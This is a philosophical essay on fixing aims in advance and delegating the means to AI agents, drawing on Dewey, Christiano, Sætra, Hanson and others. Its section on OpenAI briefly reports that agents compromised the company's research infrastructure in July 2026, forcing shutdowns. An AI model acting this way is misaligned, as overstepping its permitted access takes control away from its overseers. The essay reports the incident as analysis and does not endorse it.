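# Ends, Means and Delegation to AI: The Pragmatist Objection to Fixing Aims in Advance

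## What it means to fix an aim and delegate the means

A city council that tells an AI system to shorten residents' commutes, and lets the system choose the method, has fixed an aim and delegated the means. Some political philosophers think democracies should divide their work in roughly this way, with citizens choosing society's aims and experts working out how to achieve them. Capable AI systems could now take the experts' role. Pragmatists, philosophers who hold that people test ideas, including ideas about what is good, by acting on them, have a long-standing objection. It rests on the argument of the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) that people have to judge ends and means together. If people learn what an end is worth partly by finding out what they must give up to achieve it, then a public that settles its aims beforehand, and afterwards hears little about the means, has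 settled them too soon.

In the commuting case, the aim, or end, is the result the council wants, which is less time spent getting to work. The means are whatever the system does to reach it, along with the side effects: retimed traffic signals, a bus stop removed so that the bus runs faster, through traffic sent down a previously quiet street. A delegate chooses the means for someone else. Here the delegate is an AI system, but it could also be a transport department. Feedback is information about the means and their drawbacks that reaches citizens in time to affect their aims. A resident who reads about the bus stop in an audit, long after the council has rebuilt the road, has not received feedback in this sense.

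The example involves two delegations, since residents elect the council and the council instructs the system. This makes no difference to much of the argument, but it matters for feedback, which reaches residents only if the system reports it and the council passes it on.

The city is invented, but it has real counterparts. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a framework for AI in public administration, distinguishes government by algorithms, where systems make significant decisions, from government with algorithms, where people and systems work on those decisions together. Its example of the first is a predictive policing platform that decides on its own where patrols go. Its example of the second is a planning platform that models a policy's effects for human planners to consider in their deliberations. The commuting system belongs in the first category. Planners who read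 a forecast see the means before anyone adopts them, but a council that has only set a target might not.

### Three instructions a council could give

Suppose the council sets a bare target and tells the system only to shorten commutes. The system presumably still has to obey the law, but within the law it may sacrifice anything that nobody thought to mention. The pragmatist objection clearly applies to this instruction, and people who aren't pragmatists can accept it here too. The council has decided to pursue shorter commutes without knowing what must be sacrificed for them, and nothing anyone learns about those sacrifices can change the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* reports that Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before examining the drawbacks of the means and the consequences of success.

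A target is much harder to criticise when it comes with stated trade-offs. A trade-off is how much of one valued thing a person would give up for a given amount of another, such as how much extra waiting at crossings or noise at night they would accept for a given amount of time saved on the way to work. An outright prohibition, such as "close no bus stops", is the limiting case in which no saving is large enough. Once the system has the residents' trade-offs, it can reject a scheme whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits by their own standards. If every scheme fails, the system should leave commutes alone. This answers the simple version of the objection, because the system does take drawbacks into account.

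The remaining disagreement is about where the trade-offs come from. Dewey held that people work out how much weight to give each consideration while choosing among actual alternatives. If he was right, the figures residents supply beforehand are guesses about something they have not yet looked into. A defender of stated trade-offs can reply that most people know well enough how they feel about noise at night, and that a rough figure is better than none. Whether the objection applies to instructions that state trade-offs is therefore in dispute, and the dispute is at least partly factual.

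The council could also set a target and review it at fixed times or when some condition is met, such as noise complaints passing a certain level. Software engineers have begun to work on something similar. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that a team building an AI system should write down what may be delegated, with what degrees of authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to people. Their examples are a system that coordinates hospital discharges and another that reviews code. A council would have to answer the same questions. But people can take back control without reviewing the aim, as when a hospital takes a task back from a system and keeps pursuing the same goal.

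Review is also disputed, though for a different reason. A pragmatist accepts reopening aims but may still doubt that the review will achieve much. If residents are told only the average commuting time, they learn whether they got what they asked for, but not whether it was worth having. A defender of the division of labour can say that elections already reopen a democracy's aims every few years, so promising a review concedes nothing.

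In fixed-aim delegation, one party sets an aim and another chooses the means, with no provision for revising the aim in light of what anyone learns about the means. A bare target is the crudest form, but a target with carefully stated trade-offs also counts if nobody ever revisits it. In revisable delegation, the delegate still chooses the means, but the aim is reviewed at set times or when set conditions are met. A council can both state its trade-offs and review them.

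### Two reasons to care about the means

If the system shortened commutes by tracking every resident's phone all day without asking, many residents would object, even if the scheme worked perfectly and cost nothing. They would be objecting to the means itself. They would still want shorter commutes just as much, but would want the city to achieve them some other way.

The system might speed up the roads without doing anything improper. Over some years, people might then take jobs farther away, the shops along the slow old route might lose their passing trade, and a resident who had ranked commuting time first might find that she would rather have the old street back. She would have no complaint about how anyone behaved, but she would have learned that the aim is worth less than she thought. The pragmatist objection is about this kind of learning.

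The practical reason for keeping the two cases apart is that their remedies differ. A prohibition would prevent the phone tracking, and the council can write one in advance if somebody thinks of it. A longer list of prohibitions does not help the resident on the old street, because there is no act she would have forbidden. A single event can give people both reasons at once. If the city demolishes homes to widen a road, residents may think it has wronged the people who lived there, and may also start to wonder whether ten minutes in the morning ever mattered so much.

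The resident's change of mind can be described without any change in her values. On this description, she always had a rate at which she would exchange street life for time, and she has only now learned how much she had to give up. Dewey claimed more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people who discover that something they prize requires too great a sacrifice come to prize it less. The two descriptions may be hard to tell apart in the case of one resident, but the difference matters a great deal for delegation. If she was only unaware of how much she would give up, a system that had her rates and could forecast the loss might have spared her the whole experience. If the rates themselves changed as she lived with the result, no forecast made with the old ones would have served her.

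### AI agents, and why the division is now practical

Legislatures have long set goals for agencies and left the details to them, and software can now take similarly general instructions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can decide which actions to take in pursuit of goals that someone has given it, so the definition itself separates aims from means. Users often state those goals in ordinary language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Developers connect a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the resulting agent plans and acts with much less human oversight or help than earlier systems needed. Those earlier systems followed predefined steps, so someone had to write out the means in advance, whereas a council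 could set an agent to work with one sentence.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who delegates a task also gives the agent considerable discretion over how to do it, because high-level instructions leave most things open. The agent interprets the request, plans, acts, and decides how to report back. The paper calls this discretion unavoidable. It follows that people specify little more than a target by default, and that stating trade-offs or arranging a review takes extra work.

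The same researchers have some evidence on how much delegators notice. They catalogued 23 ways in which agents depart from users' expectations, using 163,487 Reddit posts, and then showed scenarios based on the catalogue to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants rated as most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. These are users' impressions, and the Reddit communities lean heavily towards programmers, so the result does not transfer directly to residents and their streets. It is still a discouraging sign for feedback, because these users had set the tasks themselves and had every reason to look for failures.

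*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) surveys agents across digital, social, virtual and physical settings and finds real but uneven gains in competence. It concludes that public evidence does not establish a general move to reliable autonomy without supervision. Delegation also raises questions of accountability because, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) stresses, it assigns authority and responsibility along with the task. These questions are serious but separate from the pragmatist one, since residents could know exactly whom to blame for the missing bus stop and still have learned nothing about what their aim was worth.

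### A current case: research at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI described this kind of division of labour in its own laboratories. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research, judge which results deserve following up, and make decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing systems. Fortune (2026) remarked on how careful the company was to stress that humans remain in charge.

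This is OpenAI's account of its own work, and the company calls its measurements preliminary. The case also differs from government because the people who set the priorities are experts who work alongside the agents every day, unlike the residents of a city.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every type had grown between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This is only weak support for the claim that people still set the aims, because the measure counts the text that agents produce, and deciding what to work on takes very few words. The figure for human help is more informative. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours (measured by how long a person would need) involved at least one human intervention. So the researchers were still dealing with the means after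 they had set a target, and a pragmatist would expect them to learn something by doing so. But a company that wants automated research has a reason to eliminate these interventions.

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training systems, restored them under heavy restrictions, and for two weeks paused one type of training on the latest models it meant to deploy. These responses mainly changed the means of doing the work. The statement that describes the pause still includes the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also says that whether and how to go on to AI systems that improve themselves must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices, which leaves the larger aim open, at least in words. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone at the company reconsidered the goal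 and kept it, or whether it never came up.

### Where the positions divide

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano would have citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as keeping citizens "in the driver's seat". In a passage quoted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), he assigns the choice of means to legislators. The proposal for governing with AI assigns it to AI systems instead. Pragmatists reply that citizens who aren't involved with the means are badly placed to choose the aims. A middle position, revisable delegation, lets the delegate choose the means while the aims stay under review.

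The three disagree about whether citizens can state their trade-offs in advance, whether citizens revise their aims when they learn what they would have to give up, and whether delegating to AI systems stops them from learning this. Anyone convinced that citizens can state their trade-offs accurately, and that those trade-offs won't change, has much less reason to worry about the other two questions.

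## The case for citizens setting aims and delegates choosing means

Christiano (2012) begins his argument in *Deliberative Systems* with the claim that most citizens lack the time, not the talent, to understand well how policies work. They have their own jobs, and working out law and policy is a full-time job too. After a day's work and her share of the work at home, a citizen is entitled to some rest. Even one with a strong sense of duty could read up on only a few issues. To check the commuting plan, residents would need to know how traffic responds to signal timing and what the road budget allows, and commuting is a small part of what a city deals with.

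Christiano first proposed a solution in his 1996 book *The Rule of the Many*. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) describes two requirements he had set for it. Citizens had to stay in control, and their role could not be so demanding that it conflicted with work and family. He concluded that leaving citizens only the choice of aims met both requirements, as long as everyone else in the political system faithfully pursued those aims.

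In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) counts as aims both values about outcomes and values about procedure, such as rights, together with the trade-offs between them. Citizens' choices must be definite enough to guide policymakers. Along with its target, the commuting system would therefore have the residents' trade-offs, if residents can state them in advance, and a list of rights it must not violate. Citizens also may not choose aims that conflict with the values underlying democracy, which he thinks support basic liberal rights as well.

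Christiano appeals to disagreement, rather than lack of time, to explain why experts shouldn't choose the aims too. He accepts that some people may know more than others about what a society should pursue, and that a citizen may recognise such people and listen to them. But citizens disagree so much about values, and about their order of importance, that there is no public standard for identifying these people. A state that officially gave them extra power would be publicly favouring some people's interests over others'. This argument would apply equally to an AI system that knew more about policy than anyone alive. Its knowledge of traffic, for example, would not settle how much a quiet street is worth.

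### How citizens keep control of people who know more

Few citizens write out their aims. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) reads Christiano's 2012 chapter as saying that parties and civil society groups assemble packages of aims and citizens choose among them, much as customers do. Assembling a package takes a long time. A party risks losing supporters if it ignores their values or fails to notice that those values have changed. Experts can also rule out aims that are incompatible with scientific findings.

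Once citizens have chosen a package, somebody has to turn it into policy, and citizens can't check an economist's model themselves. Christiano relies on a chain of people whose knowledge overlaps. The economist explains the theory to a policy analyst, who can follow most of it and also knows some law and politics. The analyst explains it to a politician or a fairly sophisticated journalist, who explains it to the public. Presumably something is lost at every step, but citizens end up with some idea of the reasons for and against a policy and of how far it has achieved their aims. Their choice of package constrains everyone else in the chain.

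Christiano also gives citizens an indirect role in checking whether officials and experts are pursuing the chosen aims. Ivanković finds this role unclear. It might require agencies that track each policy, compare the results with the aims and publish their findings. Or it might require only that citizens know which policies exist and judge them by how things turn out. The agencies would provide better feedback, though only about the aims citizens had already chosen.

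In Christiano's original view, a society counted as democratic if officials pursued the citizens' aims, even if citizens had no idea whether they did. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, calls this approach "reliability democracy" because it relies on dependable mechanisms for turning expertise into good decisions. She persuaded him that such mechanisms weren't enough, and he now says that citizens also need reasonable confidence that society is pursuing their aims, and some way of finding out when it isn't. He had resisted this because he feared that citizens would need the experts' own knowledge. She answered that the existing safeguards could also inform citizens. Experts compete and have incentives to expose one another's mistakes, so "alarm bells" go off when a party relies on seriously deficient science, and citizens only have to notice the alarm,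 without understanding the science.

All these safeguards depend on people who can influence how citizens see their choices. Ivanković raises the problem of framing, where equivalent descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently. Whoever describes the packages could therefore affect the result without changing their contents. Christiano agrees that this is a serious danger when citizens aren't paying close attention. He hopes that open argument between opponents will reduce opportunities for manipulation, but admits that the point needs more work.

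### Whether Christiano lets the aims change

Christiano's account of delegation allows citizens' aims to change. In 2019 he wrote that citizens' confidence in the system can play a part in "rethinking the aims", once society has done what it can to achieve them and citizens see what that society is like. He also observed that people who inform themselves may come to prefer something else, and that democrats expect this and often hope for it. Parties that adjust their packages as values change give citizens a way to act on their new preferences. This places Christiano closer than he might seem to Dewey's argument that ends and means are judged together.

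The 2019 passage still differs from the pragmatist view because the rethinking comes late, after society has already made its attempt. The alarm bells don't bring it forward, because they warn citizens about bad science or unfaithful officials, not about a policy that competent experts carry out successfully but whose result wasn't worth having. The resident who misses her old street would have to work that out for herself, find others who feel the same and vote for another package, which would probably also include positions on schools and taxes.

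Christiano accepts the economist Anthony Downs's claim that the division of labour spreads political information unevenly, so that affluent and educated people know more and politicians pay more attention to them. If so, these people may do more than their share of rethinking a society's aims. Part of his remedy is to give workers more say in how their firms are run, through unions or more directly, which he expects to improve their participation in politics too.

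### Ends by vote, means by expertise or by market

Citizens' lack of time shows at most that they may hand over the choice of means. In *Means-Based and Ends-Based Epistocracy*, the political theorist Bouke de Vries goes further, arguing that experts may choose the means even when citizens object. He holds that democratic legitimacy requires the public to take part in choosing the ends of policy, but not the means. Experts may then select the most efficient morally acceptable way of reaching those ends. His examples are compulsory vaccination and carbon taxes. If these are the best ways of protecting people from infectious diseases and dangerous climate change, a government may impose them without losing legitimacy, possibly even against the wishes of a majority.

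De Vries does not give experts the same power over ends. He draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that democracy is necessary to avoid relations of subordination between citizens. On this view, moral philosophers would not be justified in choosing a society's ends even if they chose better ones, at least where the society already meets a threshold of justice. De Vries would still let citizens fund an independent organisation of experts to advise them on how to live better.

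The carbon tax is a hard case for Christiano. Suppose a majority wants a stable climate but rejects the tax. Some of them may be wrong about what works, and then his argument seems reasonable. Others may be unwilling to give up that much for the climate. In Christiano's sense, their aim includes that trade-off, so a tax that takes more than they are willing to give up isn't a means to their aim. The experts would need to know which kind of opposition they faced before they overruled it.

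The economist Robin Hanson would let a market choose the means. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013) sets out his proposal, known as futarchy. Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare, which officials later calculate. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts it, and separately on what it will be if the government doesn't. The market cancels the bets that depend on the option not taken. Suppose the prices imply a welfare score of 103 with a road charge and 101 without it. If the difference is clear enough, the charge becomes law. Traders who know something about road charges can make money from it, while people who bet on a hunch tend to lose, and voters don't have to understand why the charge works.

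Futarchy needs an unusually complete statement of aims, because representatives have to fit every trade-off into one formula and the market gives no weight to anything they leave out. They can revise the formula later, but the prices wouldn't give them much reason to, because a price shows how a policy is expected to score, not what it would be like to live with. A resident might learn only that the road charge is expected to add two points to the score.

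### Sætra's technocracy of AI

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, considered giving the experts' job to an AI system before today's agents existed. In Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, technocrats decide policy but have no power over society's goals. His argument has three premises:

- A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
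- It should implement the policies that do best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

If all three are true, he says, a preliminary conclusion follows that AI should have the power to find and enact policies.

Sætra assumed the final premise. He did not think that the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy, and he wrote that readers could regard his paper as void unless the premise came true. His examples of what might be possible were modest. The AI Economist devised tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. In WeBuildAI, participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food, which made the service more efficient and led people to see its results as fairer. Agents that carry out general instructions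 go beyond these examples, but the premise is about making better policy, and a very capable agent might not do that.

To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines that a society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. It has clearly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions. Sætra asks whether the society should use the box and considers five objections.

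Two of the objections concern participation. Followers of Aristotle might say that people need full political participation to live satisfying lives, and many democrats think that people will reject a government in which they take no part. Sætra replies that few people take much part in politics now. He argues that more of them could follow it and join in if politics were only about fundamental values, and that projects like WeBuildAI could also involve them in designing the algorithms. He concedes that choosing values might fall short of full participation in the Aristotelian sense. He also points to philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes, who held that a government's legitimacy rests on a social contract that provides security.

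Another objection is that computers should not make decisions affecting people's lives and wellbeing, because machines aren't capable of morality. Sætra says that, taken literally, this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. He thinks the important question is who answers for the decision, which leads to the objection about accountability. Politicians can't take responsibility for an AI technocrat as they do for the civil servants they control. Sætra suggests holding the system's producers legally responsible, or setting up a council to supervise it and give it a direction and a goal.

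The transparency objection matters most for feedback, because people can't fully control a system whose decisions they can't understand. Sætra answers that politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and that a society could judge the system by its results. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a politician can question the economist and then ask another one. Judging by results also has the same problem as Christiano's indirect check, because people will see only the results that somebody decided to measure. Sætra grants that people may fear the familiar failings of human leaders less than errors they couldn't detect or correct.

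The philosopher John Danaher has argued that opaque government by algorithms is illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. The standards for human rulers would therefore apply less strongly to algorithms. This may be right about algorithms, but the officials who install them presumably still owe the public an explanation.

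Sætra concludes that the five objections don't defeat AI technocracy if people decide society's fundamental values democratically and there are control and backup mechanisms. He mentions that machine learning models trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble when the Covid-19 pandemic changed that behaviour. He leaves the details of bias, privacy and personal freedom to others. He expects policies to respond continually to changes in people's preferences, but does not discuss how people's experience of those policies might change what they prefer.

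He has since sounded more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that some technocracy is always present in a democracy, but "we should be wary of trying to go all out". According to the University of Oslo's summary of one of his lectures, he thinks democracy may need new and stronger defences if human involvement in politics really matters. So the 2020 paper is perhaps best read as a challenge to democrats to explain what would be missing if the box worked.

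### Fixing an aim so that nobody can undo it

Some aims may be worth fixing because people can predict they will be tempted to abandon them. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best today but the planner will want to depart from it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed its best-known application, to inflation, in 1983.

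Workers and firms agree wages based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less, labour is cheaper for firms and employment rises for a while. A government that has promised low inflation is therefore tempted to break its promise once the contracts are signed. Workers and firms know this, so they don't believe the promise and agree higher wages to begin with, and the country ends up with higher inflation but no rise in employment.

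A simple version of the model makes this exact. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect, both in per cent, and let b stand for how much the government values the employment that comes from surprise inflation. The government wants to make its loss as small as possible:

loss = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Once people have formed their expectations, the government minimises its loss by setting π = b. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of b, nobody is surprised, and the government's loss is b²/2. If b is 4, inflation is 4 per cent and the loss is 8. With a binding commitment to zero inflation, the loss would be 0. A promise alone won't achieve this, because if people believed it, the government could raise inflation to 4 per cent and reduce its loss to −8.

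Many countries leave interest rates to a central bank that doesn't have to win elections. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. This is probably the best-known working example of choosing an aim and delegating the means.

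The model has limited application to aims in general, because nobody in it learns anything. The government knows from the start how much harm inflation does, and it wants the same things before and after the contracts are signed. So the model gives a reason to protect an aim from temptation, but not from new knowledge about what the aim is worth. The argument also depends on other people acting on what they expect. A city that guarantees a bus route for ten years helps people decide where to live, but only if they expect the council to keep the route. A target for average commuting times may need much less protection, since fewer people plan their lives around it.

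But commitment makes aims harder to review. If firms expect ministers to loosen the inflation target whenever it becomes painful, the target loses much of its value before anyone changes it. A minister who announces that low inflation puts too many people out of work may have learned something or may want to win an election, and outsiders often can't tell which. A public review at a fixed date invites less suspicion than one a minister can call at will. British law requires the Treasury to restate the target at least once a year, so even this commitment leaves the aim open to revision.

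### Brennan's objection

Citizens who choose only aims still have to judge whether anyone is serving those aims. The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues on Bleeding Heart Libertarians that they can't judge this. He compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go. The owner can tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti even if he knows nothing about sailing, but voters have no such test. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done as well as anyone could in terrible conditions. To find out, voters would need the social science that Christiano says they lack, or would have to know which experts to believe. Brennan says that if they were good at picking experts, they would hardly need Christiano's proposal. He adds that people who leave the means entirely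 to others might become even worse at judging them.

The best reply is that people often depend successfully on knowledge they don't have. Christiano notes that people do badly when asked what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they manage to eat and use the machines. They rely on cues from others, which works if society is organised so that the cues are good. In the employment case, if unemployment barely rose in neighbouring countries, rival parties and their economists have every reason to point that out. A voter can follow the comparison even if she couldn't make it herself.

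Christiano also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright's finding that Black Americans in the South lost educational and other public resources after they lost the vote, and largely regained them fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. These voters evidently knew enough to make the vote useful. But they were choosing between candidates who offered policies as well as aims, so the finding doesn't show that voters would do as well if they judged aims alone.

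*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), a conference paper that draws on Christiano's book, takes a related reply from Aristotle, that the person who lives in a house is a better judge of it than the builder. That seems right about comfort, but the resident may not know whether another builder could have done better with the same money, which is Brennan's question. Christiano's alarm bells have a similar limit. Christiano claims only that they give citizens reasonable confidence that expert opinion isn't seriously deficient, which is enough to get rid of a terrible captain but not to find the best one.

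Hanson and Sætra can answer Brennan differently. Hanson's voters don't have to judge the traders, because traders who are wrong lose their own money. Sætra's box has a record of tests against human experts, and nobody can test a governing party like that, because a country can't repeat the same four years. Both answers require people to agree beforehand on a measure of success. They work fairly well for unemployment, but for an aim like a pleasant street, much of the difficulty is saying what would count as success.

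Brennan also raises a worry close to the pragmatists' own. Parties ask voters to choose between aims such as environmental protection and economic growth, and he thinks nobody can choose sensibly without knowing something about what each would require them to give up. Christiano makes trade-offs part of the aim, but citizens then need some of this knowledge before they choose. Brennan concludes that uninformed voters should have less power, whereas pragmatists conclude that citizens should be more involved with the means.

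## Dewey's argument that ends and means are judged together

Dewey's case for involving people in the means rests on a general theory of how they come to value things, which he developed in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939). The theory contains several claims that are easy to confuse, and some are stronger objections to setting aims in advance than others.

### Prizing and appraising

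Dewey thought the verb "to value" covers both prizing something, which means liking it and tending to go after it, and appraising it, which means judging whether it is worth going after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with ice cream. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of a cone is prizing it. A woman who has always eaten ice cream without much thought has reason to appraise it if she discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or look for a lactose-free kind. If she decides that pills are a nuisance and the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, she comes to want the lactose-free kind and knows why.

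*The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) quotes Dewey's remark that valuation takes place only when "there is something the matter", such as a need or a conflict between things a person wants. So Dewey wasn't asking citizens to keep re-examining every aim they have, such as their aims for transport when the buses run well and nobody minds the traffic.

In Dewey's early work, prizing and appraising sound like two different kinds of activity. He later wrote that he had separated them too sharply, and that they are phases in one development. Eames finds problems either way. If they are separate, Dewey has to explain how a considered judgment connects with the liking that came before it. If they differ only in degree, his theory may reduce all valuing to immediate feeling, or all of it to thought. Eames believes other parts of Dewey's philosophy can provide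 an answer.

This dispute has some bearing on delegation. Citizens could do the prizing and leave the appraising to officials or machines if the two activities were separate. But if they are phases of one process, a citizen who only prizes has done only part of it. She can still get help with the rest, as a patient does when a doctor explains what a treatment would involve and leaves the decision to her.

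On Dewey's account, someone who appraises a course of action predicts that it would have certain consequences and that she would value them. She tests this prediction by acting on it. Argument can make it plausible beforehand but can't confirm it. Because circumstances change, even a judgment that has passed many tests is provisional.

Such a prediction can go wrong because the expected consequences don't follow, as when the lactose-free ice cream also makes the woman ill. It can also go wrong when everything happens as she expected but she doesn't like it. A forecaster who knows enough chemistry can warn her about the illness. Her disappointment is harder to forecast because it depends on how she will react, though someone who knows her tastes well might make a good guess.

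A failed test may even show that the person trying to solve a problem has misunderstood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis after a treatment fails. A council that cuts commuting times and still receives complaints might discover that residents hated not knowing when they would arrive and didn't much mind a long journey.

### Aims as guides to action

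Dewey calls an aim that guides present action an end-in-view. It is an idea of a result, and a person holds it as a hypothesis that she may have to correct. Dewey points out in *Means and Ends* (1938) that a man's idea of the house he is going to build differs from the finished house. The idea is itself a means, because he uses it to direct the work.

*Human Nature and Conduct* describes how aims arise. People threw things and shot arrows before they aimed at anything. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and set up targets to make shooting more effective and interesting. A sailor heads for a port, but starts doing something else once he arrives. Dewey therefore called ends "redirecting pivots in action" and denied that they are final stopping places beyond it.

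In the same chapter, Dewey says that an aim begins as a wish and becomes an aim only when someone works out the means of achieving it. Flying was only a wish until people studied how birds stay up despite being heavier than air. By this standard, a resident who wants a shorter commute but has no idea how anyone could shorten it has only a wish. This seems too strict as a definition of the word "aim", since a patient can aim to recover even if only her doctor knows how. But it is easy to want something while ignoring everything else that would have to change, and a patient who hasn't heard about the treatment is in that position.

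Dewey also considered people who have no part in setting their aims. If generation after generation had to shoot at targets that others had made, he wrote, shooting would come to seem an unnatural duty. In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he says that unequal social relations put people in this position, so that their supposed aims really serve other people's purposes. Dewey's complaint about imposed aims doesn't apply to Christiano's citizens, because they choose their own aims and leave others to carry them out. But they may miss what people learn by carrying out aims themselves.

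Dewey objected to fixed ends mainly because they stop people from noticing consequences. A single attractive result can hide all the others, as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. Someone who lies to save a soul still damages trust. Dewey concluded that an end can't justify the means if "the end" refers to one chosen result, because every act has several results. He returned to the subject in *Means and Ends*, a response to an essay by Leon Trotsky, at a time when Stalin's supporters were defending his purges as necessary to preserve a socialist regime.

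Dewey explained people's attachment to fixed ends partly by their love of certainty and their fear of the new. This may be true of many people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Some people fix an end because they have thought about the consequences. For example, a government may bind itself to low inflation because it expects to be tempted to let inflation rise.

### The walker who stops at a ditch

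The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Dewey's book *How We Think*. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. At first she stops, unsure what to do. Then she thinks "I need to jump across", and after that "I need to build a bridge". Each thought describes her problem, suggests a solution, and gives her something to find out, such as whether she can jump that far or whether there is a log nearby. If she finds a log and a place where the ditch is narrow enough, she can describe the problem and its solution together by saying that she needs to drag the log to that place and walk over it.

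Up to this point, reaching the lake seems to be her settled aim, and she is only looking for a way to get there. Then she notices that the log is narrow at one end. She has bad balance and a fall would seriously injure her, so she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. She might also see a hungry-looking bear on the far side, which would make it dangerous to arrive even if the crossing were easy. So she has to consider both the drawbacks of the means and the consequences of reaching the end.

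The example doesn't show whether her liking for the lake has changed. Suppose the bear has gone and a man comes along with a wide plank. If she crosses at once, as keen as before, she never liked the lake any less and had only found the crossing too dangerous. If he asks what she wanted there and she realises that she just wanted to sit by some water, which she can do at a stream on this side, her aim was less definite than she had thought. If she became so absorbed in the woods while looking for a log that she no longer cares about the lake, her values have changed.

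Let v be how much she values being at the lake and c how much she minds the crossing, so that going is worth v − c. Suppose v is 10 and the log makes c 12. Going is then worth −2, so she stays where she is. The plank reduces c to 1 and leaves v at 10, so going is worth 9. In the version where the woods absorb her, v has fallen, perhaps to 0, so going is worth −1 even with the plank. In the version with the stream, nobody could have written down v correctly at the start, because she hadn't decided what she wanted the lake for.

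Dewey's theory contains a claim corresponding to each of these versions.

### Costs change what is worth pursuing

Learning what it takes to reach an end changes how much the end is worth pursuing. This claim rests on modest premises. Reaching an end requires means, which take time, effort or money and have side effects, and the end has further consequences once reached. How far an end is worth pursuing depends on all of these as well as on how much a person likes it. People usually don't know all of them when they set an aim.

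These premises are surely true, and they rule out specifying a target alone. Somebody should look at the log first, but the cost claim doesn't show that it has to be the walker. A friend who knew about her balance and how much she would mind an injury could inspect the log and advise her to go home. People who think citizens can state their trade-offs in advance can therefore accept the cost claim completely.

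### Ends are indefinite until someone considers the means

The vagueness claim is that an end remains indefinite until its means are known. Its premises are that people's stated aims usually fit several quite different results, and that choosing between means often involves choosing between those results. If a council asks for "shorter commutes" without saying whose, a system might shorten the average commute by speeding up the main roads but do nothing for the people with the longest journeys. Whoever chose to speed up those roads would have decided part of the council's aim, perhaps without noticing.

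The American philosopher Henry Richardson calls the process of making an aim definite "specification", and he gives a more exact account of it, above all in his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A new statement of an end specifies an old one if whatever satisfies the new statement also satisfies the old, and if the new statement adds relevant detail, such as who, where, when or by what means. People mostly hold their ends with an unspoken "generally speaking", which Richardson removes for this test.

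"Get to the lake without risking a bad fall" specifies "get to the lake", because anyone who does the first has also done the second. The walker who settles for the stream has specified a broader aim, such as spending the afternoon by water, and found that it never required the lake. She hasn't specified the aim of getting to the lake, because sitting by a stream isn't a way of getting there. Giving up on water and going home would not be specification at all. Richardson's definition therefore covers less than Dewey's talk of revising ends, but it makes clear which end a person has kept and which she has dropped.

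Richardson also argues that a person can judge between specifications by how well each fits with her other commitments, without needing a further end to measure them by. Suppose a council wants safe streets and also wants children to play outside. If it takes "safe streets" to mean few traffic injuries, it could succeed by fencing off the pavements and frightening parents into keeping children indoors. Its two aims would support each other if it took the phrase to mean streets where children can play and cars rarely hurt them. Richardson departs from Dewey, who was reluctant to give ultimate ends any role, by holding that people can have final ends, wanted for their own sake, and still reason about them.

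Two specifications of an aim may fit a person's other aims equally well. Someone then has to choose between them, and if the aim belongs to the citizens, they have a good claim to make that choice, or at least to know that somebody made it.

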